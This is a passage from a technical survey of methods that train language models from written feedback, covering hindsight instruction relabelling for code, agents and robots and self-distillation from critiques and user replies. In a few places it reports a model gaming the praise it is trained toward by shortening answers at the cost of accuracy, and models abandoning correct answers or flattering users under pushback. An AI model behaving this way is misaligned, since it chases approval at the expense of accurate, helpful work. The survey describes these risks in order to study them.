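| 10 | 215 | 51% | 44% |

The model gets better at earning the praise that the trainer asks for, which the proof about the praise rate guarantees, but it gets worse at mathematics. If the trainer asked only for "correct", the model would shift to long solutions and its accuracy would rise towards 80%. In this example the answers can't become shorter than 200 tokens, but a real model can always leave out another step.

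The remedy was to remove every condition that mentions length. Answers then grew steadily longer during training, as they usually do under GRPO, and the loss was more stable. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that solving math problems reliably requires long chains of reasoning.

That solution works once somebody has noticed the problem. Length is easy to notice because a program can count tokens. Reviewers may also praise a confident tone or a familiar layout, and the loop would amplify these in the same way. A trainer could catch some of these cases by listing the most common words in the praise and tracking the qualities they describe in the model's answers.

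### Criticism of an earlier attempt

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use written feedback. It arranges the training methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from preference learning, which reduces a judgement to a single number, to methods that keep the whole comment. It places the feedback-conditional policy among the latter and describes *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* as earlier work in the same direction.

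Written criticism can be used in two kinds of training data. In one, each example consists of an input, a critique of a first response, and an improved response. In the other, used by Luo and colleagues, there is no improved response, because the comment describes the very answer that the model learns to write. If a comment such as "the date is wrong" comes between a bad answer and a corrected one, the model learns to fix dates, but if it comes before the answer it describes, the model learns to write wrong dates on request. Chain of Hindsight is close to the kind with an improved response, except that its feedback indicates only which answer is worse.

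*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes feedback-conditioned policies as treating feedback as a goal, while its own approach treats feedback as a state, meaning information about whether the model has achieved the user's goal. Specific criticism is much more useful as a state than as a goal. For example, a compiler error message is a poor goal because nobody wants a program that produces it, but the message is very helpful for repairing a faulty program.

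Several other methods from 2026 also use criticism to improve on an attempt. *MulFeRL* (2026) addresses a weakness of GRPO with right/wrong rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the result is 0 for each one, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to practise. *MulFeRL* adds verbal feedback on these failed answers so the model can learn from them.

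Training on hindsight labels can also use a group of answers that are all wrong, since four wrong answers with four different comments make four training examples. But under a label like "clear but wrong", they mainly teach the model to produce wrong answers of that kind, and Luo and colleagues discarded problems with only wrong answers from their offline data. A critique that leads to a correct second attempt adds the correct answer that the group lacked.

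In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model writes a draft, and a judge gives it a reward and a comment. The model then refines the draft with the comment in its input. GRPO on the refined versions improves the model's ability to use comments, and training also teaches it to do better without one. Users therefore don't have to supply a comment, whereas a feedback-conditional policy still needs praise in its input.

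A third way to use criticism is to train the model to generate it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the policy to predict the critique c of its own answer y to a prompt x. This maximises log π(c | x, y), whereas the feedback-conditional policy maximises log π(y | x, c). The model can then learn from every token of the critique, even when the answer failed. This term is added to the usual RL objective, so the model continues to practise solving problems.

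Luo and colleagues also tested critique fine-tuning, which trains a model only to write critiques. When they used the same short comments as in their own method, the base model's average in mathematics fell from 27.0 to 9.1. They attribute the drop to the coarse comments and note that critique fine-tuning can work well with detailed, high-quality critiques.

All these methods are vulnerable to bad criticism, though in different ways. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to act on comments may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Such a model will replace a correct answer when a user objects to it. A feedback-conditional policy is less likely to learn this behavior, because its training data never contain an answer that changes in response to a comment. It is vulnerable instead to false praise, which gives a wrong answer the label that users will request.

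## Rewriting the instruction to fit the output

A feedback-conditional policy needs praise in its input when it is used, but a model trained with instructions as labels needs only the user's request. A label such as "summarise this article in five sentences" has the same form as an ordinary request, so the request can take the label's place.

For text and for agents that act in the world, another model usually has to judge whether the output solves the new task, but computer programs need no such judgement.

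### Programs that solve a different task

Suppose someone wants a program that turns the list [3, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 3], and the model writes one that sorts the list. The program fails because it returns [1, 2, 3], but it correctly solves the task of turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. The trainer can run the program to find its output, then label it with that task. The new label is always correct if the program is deterministic.

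CodeIt (Butt et al., 2024) applies the idea to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The model writes a program for each puzzle, and CodeIt replaces the target grids with the grids the program produced. It then trains the model on these new puzzles, giving priority to programs that solved an original puzzle. CodeIt solved 15% of the evaluation puzzles, the best reported result at the time. SOAR (Pourcel et al., 2025) alternates between an evolutionary search, in which the model writes and repairs programs, and training on relabelled attempts from that search. It solved 52% of ARC's public test set, but it used larger models and far more search, so the two figures are weak evidence of how much the relabelling contributed.

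A rewritten instruction can match the output and still be a poor label. Sorting [3, 1, 2] and moving its first number to the end both give [1, 2, 3], so a single example isn't enough to identify which rule the program follows. More examples fix this. A program that returns its input unchanged is harder to deal with, because it perfectly follows an instruction that nobody would give.

### Right and wrong answers as instructions

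Zhang and colleagues believe that their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, was the first to apply hindsight relabelling to language models. It alternates between two phases:

1. Online sampling. The model receives questions with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities as they are and so keeps the answers varied.
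2. Offline relabelling. A script compares each final answer with an answer key. Right answers keep their instruction, and wrong ones get "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The trainer then makes ten training passes before sampling again.

This label can be only one of two instructions, so it carries no more information than the "good" and "bad" tokens of the earlier methods. The framework allows richer instructions, but the experiments don't test them.

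The method also relabels partial outputs. It picks a random position in an answer, moves everything before it into the input, and trains the model to write the rest under an instruction that fits that part. In principle, each paragraph of a long answer could have its own instruction. Here the script checks only the final answer, so every part gets the same instruction and the main effect is to train more on later tokens. The sample answers in the paper are mostly a single letter in brackets, so there is little to split.

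The training loss has three terms:

L = L_supervised + α L_contrastive + β L_entropy, with α = 1 and β = 0.001.

The supervised term is ordinary SFT on the answer, given the question and the new instruction. The contrastive term compares the examples in a batch. If P_ik is the log-probability of answer i given the question and instruction of example k, the term is

L_contrastive = −Σ_i log [exp(P_ii) / Σ_k exp(P_ik)].

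Suppose a batch has two examples, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 under its own question and instruction and 0.3 under those of the other example. The loss for this answer is −log(0.6 / 0.9) = 0.41. If the second probability drops to 0.06, the loss drops to 0.10. Training on this loss should stop the model from ignoring the instruction, although the model can also lower the loss by telling the questions apart.

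The entropy term penalises the model for being too certain, so that it keeps trying different answers. Label smoothing has a similar effect, because it takes a fifth of the target probability from the token the model should predict and spreads it over the vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, separately on 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection. The averages below come from the paper's per-task scores. The second column leaves out two tasks in which the model must work out who holds which ball after five or seven people swap them.

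| | All 12 tasks | Without the two ball tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 39.5 |
| Filtered imitation | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 64.1 | 73.9 |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | 67.7 | 70.8 |

Relabelling beats fine-tuning on the answer key only because of those two tasks, where relabelling scored 61.2 and 42.6 and fine-tuning scored 17.0 and 13.4, about what guessing would give. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller model, it scored 36.8 with five people and 68.3 with seven, although seven should be harder. Such erratic results suggest that luck decides whether a run learns the task, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. The lead over filtered imitation is more reliable, since it is still six points without the ball tasks. PPO was a weak baseline because it updated only two of the model's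 layers and used settings chosen on a single task.

The researchers removed three components in turn and retrained on three of the tasks:

| | Geometric shapes | Balls, three people | Logical deduction, three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.7 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| Full method | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| No partial outputs | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| No entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
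| No label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |

Without label smoothing, training reduced the model's accuracy on logical deduction to below that of random guessing among three options. This is probably because ten passes over its own answers make the model assign very high probability to the answers it gave first. It then keeps sampling those answers and may never produce the right answer to a hard question.

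Relabelling alone is therefore not enough, and something has to keep the samples varied. The sensitivity to settings also weakens the comparison with filtered imitation. That baseline used the same settings, but nobody showed that they suited it equally well. Changing the settings can move a score by 40 to 70 points, while the methods differ by 11.5 on average. The paper does not test the method without the contrastive term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

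### Deleting the constraints that an answer missed

Marking an answer right or wrong is crude when the request has many parts, such as a product description in Spanish, under 50 words, with no exclamation marks. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the parts of the request that the answer satisfied and deletes the rest. Its method, Hindsight instruction Replay, has a similar name to the one above but comes from a different group.

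The method addresses a shortage of answers that meet every constraint in a request. The training set has 16,969 requests with about seven constraints each. If an answer has an independent 0.6 probability of meeting each of seven constraints, it meets all seven 2.8% of the time, and a group of six answers contains no such answer 84% of the time. Rewarding the fraction of constraints met avoids this shortage, but a single score doesn't show which constraints the answer missed.

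For each request, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes six answers. Programs check constraints such as length, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, judges those such as style. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it meets every constraint.
2. The trainer picks two failed answers to replay, using a score that adds the model's uncertainty while writing the answer to λ times the fraction of constraints met.
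3. A program deletes the unmet constraints from the request, and the answer earns a reward of 1 for this shorter request.
4. RL updates the model on the six original answers and the two replays together.

Each replayed answer appears twice. It gets no reward under the full request and a full reward under the shorter one, which leaves out only the requirements the answer failed to meet.

The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step. Uncertainty is summed over all tokens, so a 500-token answer with an average uncertainty of 0.3 would score 150, and the constraints could add at most 2 at the start. After 100 steps, λ is about 263 and the constraints matter more. The trainer therefore begins with varied failures and moves towards near misses.

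The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, computed from the paper's results, for three small models.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| RL, reward for meeting every constraint | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| RL, reward for the fraction met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Replay of randomly chosen answers | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Replay of selected answers | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

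Random replay improved on RL with the same strict reward by 2.2 to 3.4 points, and the selection rule added another 1.0 to 1.8, so most of the benefit comes from relabelling itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the judge in the evaluation, so the models may have learned its biases. But their gain of 4.7 to 6.4 points over strict RL on IFBench is good evidence of a real improvement, because IFBench uses programs to check kinds of constraint that its designers intended to be unfamiliar.

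One weakness is that the reward covers only the constraints. If an answer met none of them, the shorter request would contain only the task, and the answer would earn full reward for that request even if it was off topic.

### Goals that an agent meets along the way

A language model acting as an agent can achieve several things in one attempt. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It took a mug from the coffee machine and put it on the fridge instead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, turn this into a demonstration of "put a mug on a fridge". Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, repeats these steps:

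1. The agent attempts 18 tasks.
2. A larger model reads each finished attempt, along with a description of six kinds of goal, and lists every goal that the agent achieved. It does this for successful attempts too, since the agent may have done other things on the way.
3. For each goal, the program cuts the attempt off at the step that achieved it. The larger model marks each remaining action as relevant to the goal or not.
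4. SFT trains the agent on these demonstrations, mixed with correct ones from the dataset. Only the relevant actions carry loss.

Masking the irrelevant actions addresses a problem GCSL left open. An agent looking for a cup may open four cupboards before it picks up a mug, and plain imitation would teach it to open cupboards whenever it is asked to move a mug.

The trainer also samples some demonstrations more often than others, with the weight

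w = (n / T)^0.8 · n,

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number. A direct two-step solution gets a weight of 2. Five relevant actions out of ten get 2.9, but five out of thirty get only 1.2. The rule favours long tasks, provided that the agent did not wander about too much.

The agent was Llama-3.2-1B and the labeller was Llama-3.3-70B, both open models from Meta. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld with 800 correct demonstrations and with the full set of more than 3,200.

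| | 800, familiar rooms | 800, new rooms | All, familiar rooms | All, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct demonstrations only | 62.9 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Hindsight Supervised Learning | 85.0 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| Without the weights | 82.1 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Without masking | 62.9 | 58.2 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| Only the final goal of failed attempts | 79.3 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 70.2 |

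The agent did better with 800 demonstrations and the relabelled attempts than with 3,200 demonstrations alone. But the gain almost disappeared when the researchers removed the masking, so with a weak agent the detours cancel out nearly all the benefit of the new goals. The method in the last row, which is the closest to classic relabelling, did worse than no relabelling when the full dataset was used. Li and colleagues attribute this to a better agent producing fewer failures to relabel.

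The main result holds across three random seeds, with an average of 96.3 in new rooms against 75.9 for SFT. Gains were smaller on tasks with less variety. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where each attempt ends in one purchase, the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5.

When the labeller, Llama-3.3-70B, had to do the chores itself, with worked examples in its prompt, it succeeded only 34% of the time in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. But the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand and found 180 correct. Recognising what happened is evidently much easier than making it happen, which is the main reason to expect relabelling to work for agents. However, labelling took 62 of the roughly 98 seconds that each training step needed.

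### From a failed request to an accepted goal

ALFWorld's six kinds of goal make the labeller's job easier. Requests to an agent on the web have no such list, so Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, has one language model write the new request freely and a second model check it. One of the paper's own examples shows the whole process:

1. Request. A user of GitLab, a website for software projects, asks for all their open issues in one project that nobody has updated for 30 days, with labels.
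2. Attempt. The agent opens a page that lists 11 open issues with their labels and dates. It filters for issues updated in the last 30 days and gets 8. It then reports 8 open issues, all of them recent, and no stale ones.
3. Failure check. The pipeline decides that the attempt broke a constraint of the request because no issue was stale. It considers this a minor fault and gives the attempt a weight of 0.82. It would discard anything below 0.3.
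4. Outcome. A model extracts the facts that the agent found, without reference to what the user wanted.
5. New request. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turns these facts into a request for all the user's open issues in the project, with labels and dates. It gives this a confidence of 0.86.
6. Second opinion. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, compares the new request with the attempt and gives it 0.91. Both scores are high enough, so the pair joins the training data.

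The accepted pair is wrong. Eight of the 11 issues were recent and three were stale, so the original request had an answer, which the agent missed. The agent also fails the new request, because it never lists the issues. Both judges accepted the pair because the 11 issues were on the page the agent had opened. A model that trains on this pair learns to answer a request for a list with an incorrect count. If the pipeline had cut the attempt after its first step, as Li and colleagues do, "open the page with my open issues" would have been an accurate instruction.

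Ding used GPT-3.5-turbo to collect 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at 612 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites, and kept another 200 tasks for testing. The pipeline accepted new requests for 71.5% of the failures, at a total cost of about $3. Ding trained with both SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected example and needs no separate reward model. Both examples in a pair contain the same attempt, but the preferred one has the new request and the rejected one has the original. Hindsight instruction Replay contrasts two requests in the same way.

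These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Success rate | New requests that people judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% | – |
| Full method, two judges | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| One judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Full method without DPO | 24.0% | 2.9% |
| No minimum confidence | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Random requests instead of new ones | 20.4% | – |

Training with random requests still beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points, so nearly a third of the full method's gain didn't depend on the new request matching the output. The model may have just learned to operate the websites. The other 6.1 points can be attributed to relabelling. On ToolBench, a test of using online services through their programming interfaces, the same model's score rose from 61.2% to 72.6%.

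Repeating the process added little improvement. A second round, using new failures from the improved model, raised the WebArena success rate to 27.9%, and a third raised it to 28.2%, while the share of accepted requests fell to 66%.

### Scoring every attempt against the new goal

AgentHER and Hindsight Supervised Learning use a relabelled attempt only as an example of success. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from attempts that fail the new goal. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot makes eight attempts at one instruction, such as "put the green container in the bowl". If fewer than 80% succeed, relabelling begins:

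1. A model that understands video watches one randomly chosen failure. It also gets a list of the objects in the scene. It writes an instruction for what the robot did, perhaps "put the tape in the bowl", or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched no object.
2. The same model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
3. GRPO trains on these scores as well as on the original ones.

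The original scores give GRPO no training signal because all eight attempts failed. If three of them put the tape in the bowl, the new scores average 0.375, and GRPO makes those three more likely under the new instruction and the other five less likely.

The robot acted on one instruction but is trained on another. An exact correction for this mismatch multiplies together the probability ratios from every step so far. Over a long attempt, the product gets close to zero, with a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, whose median is 0.94. Using one ratio introduces some bias, but the exact correction did worse than plain GRPO.

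They tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks whose instructions differ from those in the robot's demonstrations. The method matched GRPO's final performance after about 6 training steps instead of 30, and it could use 70–80% of the groups, compared with 20–40% for GRPO. On a real robot arm, the success rate at putting the green container in the bowl rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. The real-robot result covers only one task on one robot, but the method also outperformed GRPO in simulation, where results were averaged over four seeds.

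Several controls show that the new instructions matter. Rewording the original instruction, rescoring attempts under it and giving random rewards each helped only a little. In another test, the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups while the robot learned to close a microwave, and success fell from 94% to 0%. The robot had never closed the microwave, so it had nothing else to learn from. Random requests did far less damage in AgentHER, probably because its training data also included 500 real successes.

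Xu and colleagues also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling to one group of simulated tasks. It reached 1.5% after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. Imitating relabelled attempts may well suit these tasks poorly. The low score could also reflect how Xu and colleagues ran the method, since changing one setting can make it collapse.

### When the output does not satisfy the new goal

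Ding's results suggest that a model can tolerate some false goals. Even with 15% of the goals invalid, training on the relabelled failures beat training on successes alone. The simulated agent in the first section also learned a good deal from labels that were often wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge but never put it inside, and the labeller recorded the goal as "put a cool tomato in fridge". If the labeller makes this mistake every time, the agent learns to stop one step early when asked to put a cool tomato in the fridge.

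A second judge catches only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the first. Three human annotators found 97.1% of the goals valid with two judges (4 of 137 were invalid) and 94.1% with one (10 of 169 were invalid). The difference favors two judges but is small. In the GitLab example, two models from different companies both mistook what was on the page for the agent's answer. Also, if no request passes both judges, AgentHER's published procedure can accept one that the first judge scored slightly below the threshold and the second judge never checked.

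The most reliable check is a program, as with CodeIt. ALFWorld already tests whether an agent has met its original goal, so a trainer could run a similar test for the new goal. Where only a model can judge, the robot experiments support letting it abstain. Success improved more slowly when Xu and colleagues removed the answer "Nothing" or the verdict "unsure". Withholding the list of objects also slowed improvement. For agents that report back to a user, the judge should check the final answer separately from what the agent saw along the way.

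### When the new goals are too easy

Relabelled goals occur as often as the model achieves them, which may be very different from how often users want them. Suppose a request has five constraints, and the model independently meets three of them 90% of the time each, one 50% of the time and one 10% of the time. After the trainer deletes the unmet constraints from the failed requests, each of the three easy constraints remains in about 90% of the rewritten requests and the hardest in about 7%, so the model mostly practises what it can already do.

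Relabelling still helps with the hardest constraint, which 10% of answers meet. Without relabelling, an answer earns a reward only if it meets all five constraints, and just 3.6% do. With relabelling, every answer that meets the hardest constraint can count as a success, even if it misses others.

Li and colleagues observed this drift in ALFWorld. Moving one object and moving two objects were about equally common in the original data, but moving one was twice as common among the relabelled goals. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of them, because the agent rarely did it by accident. After training with 800 correct demonstrations, the agent always succeeded at moving one object but only 55% of the time at the lamp task. The weights favoured harder goals, but weighting can't add examples of things the agent never does.

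The other methods also try to limit the drift. CodeIt prioritises solutions of real puzzles, Hindsight Instruction Replay shifts towards near misses, and Xu and colleagues keep training on the original instruction. AgentHER calls for new requests as complex as the original ones. Its accepted goals covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the successful attempts, so relabelling broadened the data there. Before training, a trainer can similarly compare the task types covered by the new goals with those in a sample of real requests.

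Some new goals are unwanted, no matter how difficult they are. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, rewriting the instruction to fit turns the mistake into a correct example of deleting that folder. Li and colleagues suggest scoring each new goal by its usefulness to the user and filtering out harmful ones with a separate safety model, but they have not tested either idea.

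## Training the model to do without the label

Rewriting the instruction lets a model do without a label but also changes the task the model practises. An agent that fails to cool a cup learns to put a mug on a fridge, which may not help it cool the cup.

In 2026 several groups found a way to remove the label from the model's input and keep only the user's request. Their methods compute two sets of probabilities for the same output. One set comes from the student, which is the model given only the request. The other comes from the self-teacher, which is the same model given the request and feedback on the output. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. Users then run the student, so they don't have to supply a label.

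A self-teacher also treats the feedback as a correction instead of a label. Say a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, gets one that returns `range(1, n + 1)`, and replies "Don't include n." A feedback-conditional policy would take the reply as a label for this function, whereas a self-teacher gives a lower probability to the `+ 1` that made the range include n.

### From revised answers to revised probabilities

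An obvious way to use a correction is to show it to the model and have the model revise its answer. SFT then trains the model to give the revised answer to the original request, without the correction. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, and Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, fine-tuned models on such revisions. Both build on a 2022 proposal by Snell and colleagues to train a model to respond without extra context the way it already responds with it.

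Fine-tuning on revisions requires the model to write every answer twice. It also trains the model only on the better version, so the loss contains no information about the mistakes in the first version.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* in January 2026, avoids both. It repeats four steps:

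1. Sample. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. Obtain feedback. For a program, this might be an error message or a list of failed tests.
3. Recompute. The self-teacher gets the question and the feedback. The software then feeds it the student's original answer and records, at every position, the probability it gives to each possible next token. The self-teacher writes nothing itself.
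4. Update. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the recorded ones.

If another answer to the same question passed, the self-teacher's prompt also includes that answer as a correct solution. This solution comes from the student's own samples, so the method doesn't need a stronger model or an expert.

The loss adds up the divergence between the two distributions over all positions t of the answer y:

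L = Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π̄(· | x, f, y_<t)),

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y_<t is the text before position t. The bar means that training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. Without this restriction, the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

### What happens at one position

Just after `range(1, n` in the function above, the student might give "+" a probability of 0.4 and the closing bracket 0.2, while the self-teacher might give them 0.1 and 0.5.

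| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | log(self-teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| ) | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 |
| each of the others | 0.4 in total | unchanged | 0 |

The last column is the token's advantage, A. The loss at this position is the student's average of −A, or 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.37. Its gradient is

−Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) · A(v) · ∇ log π(v | x, y_<t),

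where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Differentiating the logarithm inside A adds another term, but it vanishes because the probabilities always sum to 1. Gradient descent therefore makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This is the same form as an ordinary RL update, so a trainer can reuse existing RL software and replace only the advantages.

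GRPO's advantage is much coarser because it is the same for every token in an answer. If this function fails while others pass, GRPO lowers the probability of "def" and "return" as much as it lowers the probability of the faulty "+". SDPO leaves the probabilities of most tokens in the answer alone and raises the probability of the closing bracket, which the student never wrote. When Hübotter and colleagues ran this example on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the two distributions differed noticeably at only a few tokens.

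The extra computation is modest because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one. To save memory, the software compares probabilities for only the student's 100 or so most likely tokens at each position and treats the rest as a single token.

### Keeping the self-teacher steady

The student and the self-teacher share their weights, so every update also changes the target. An error in the self-teacher's probabilities passes to the student, and from there into the next self-teacher. Hübotter and colleagues compared several ways of slowing this down on a set of programming problems:

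| Weights of the self-teacher | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The current student's | 36.1% |
| The original model's, never updated | 48.8% |
| A slow-moving average of the student's | 49.3% |
| A mixture of the current and original models | 50.6% |

Training eventually diverged when the self-teacher used the current student's weights. A fixed self-teacher provided most of the benefit, and updating it slowly gave slightly better results.

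They also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. KL has no upper limit, so one position can dominate the update if the self-teacher gives almost no probability to a token that the student often writes there. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. In the worked example, it is 0.08, compared with 0.37 for KL.

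### Results against GRPO

The programming problems were the 131 contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers, which is similar to the older revision methods, reached 42.7%.

The researchers seem to have trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, holding back half of each problem's tests for the evaluation. The scores therefore measure how well a method learns to solve the problems it trains on, not how well it does on new ones. SDPO and GRPO can still be compared, because both were run under the same conditions.

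A further test varied what the self-teacher could see:

| In the self-teacher's input | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A passing answer from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's original answer | 44.5% |

These runs were shorter, so the comparison with GRPO's 41.2% is rough. Even so, error messages alone don't seem to give SDPO an advantage over GRPO; it also needs a correct answer. The original answer did harm because it made the self-teacher more likely to repeat the same mistake.

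SDPO can also work without written feedback, as long as some answers in the group pass. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on four science subjects and on choosing the right call to a software tool. Each training run lasted five hours.

| | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
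| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The paper reports averages of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, although the figures in its table average 70.0% and 66.8%. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo. More than two thirds of SDPO's lead comes from one run, Olmo on chemistry, and over the other nine runs the lead averages about one point. SDPO learned faster in several cases, and its answers averaged less than a third the length of GRPO's.

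SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback in its input, which improves with size. It was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and clearly better on the larger ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, it was worse than GRPO. Mixing the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Learning from the user's next message

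Only some tasks produce error messages or test results, but every chatbot receives replies from its users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the feedback.

In one example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only". The self-teacher gets the original question, the complaint, and a note that the complaint is a future message that should guide the answer. With the complaint in its prompt, the self-teacher should be unlikely to continue after "YES", so the extra words should get a negative advantage.

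Many replies are unrelated to the previous answer. In another example, the user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, and the advantages were close to zero throughout. The method therefore needs no separate step to decide which replies count as feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations with roughly 50,000 replies. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a reference answer. The ArenaHard column shows scores on that benchmark's mathematics and coding questions.

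| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval improved for all four models. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but the other improvements were small, and some of the Olmo gains could easily be noise. Qwen3-4B's scores on mathematics and coding fell.

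The gains come from the users' replies, not from imitating GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, rather than the models in training, wrote the answers in these conversations, so the researchers tested for imitation by running ordinary SFT on the same answers with Qwen3-4B. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that keeps about 3% of a larger set, selected because the users in them express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and lost 0.6 points on ArenaHard instead of gaining 1.5.

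The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B simulate a user who likes concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on the simulated user's replies. The adapted model's summaries beat the original's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 replies and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, the model soon adapted to the new preferences. In a longer test with 1,500 replies, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

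These simulated users were much easier to learn from than real ones. The simulator was told to comment only on style, and briefly, and the same model then judged the results with the same profile in its prompt. The judge was also told to ignore factual errors, so the tests don't show whether the summaries stayed accurate. Real users' replies can also push a model towards unsafe behaviour or flattery, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such harmful feedback from useful corrections.

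### Does it maximise the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why users' replies should make a model more helpful. Let r(x, y) be the reward that the user privately gives to answer y, and let o be the user's reply. They show that the advantage of a whole answer, averaged over possible replies, equals

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where Z is a normalising term. On this view, SDPO maximises a reward that nobody ever has to measure. The result requires two assumptions, which the authors call idealised:

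- The user chooses replies with probability p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)), so replies that bring more reward are exponentially more likely.
- The self-teacher follows Bayes' rule exactly, so π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).

Even then, Z depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel when one compares two answers. The answer with the higher advantage may therefore not have the higher reward.

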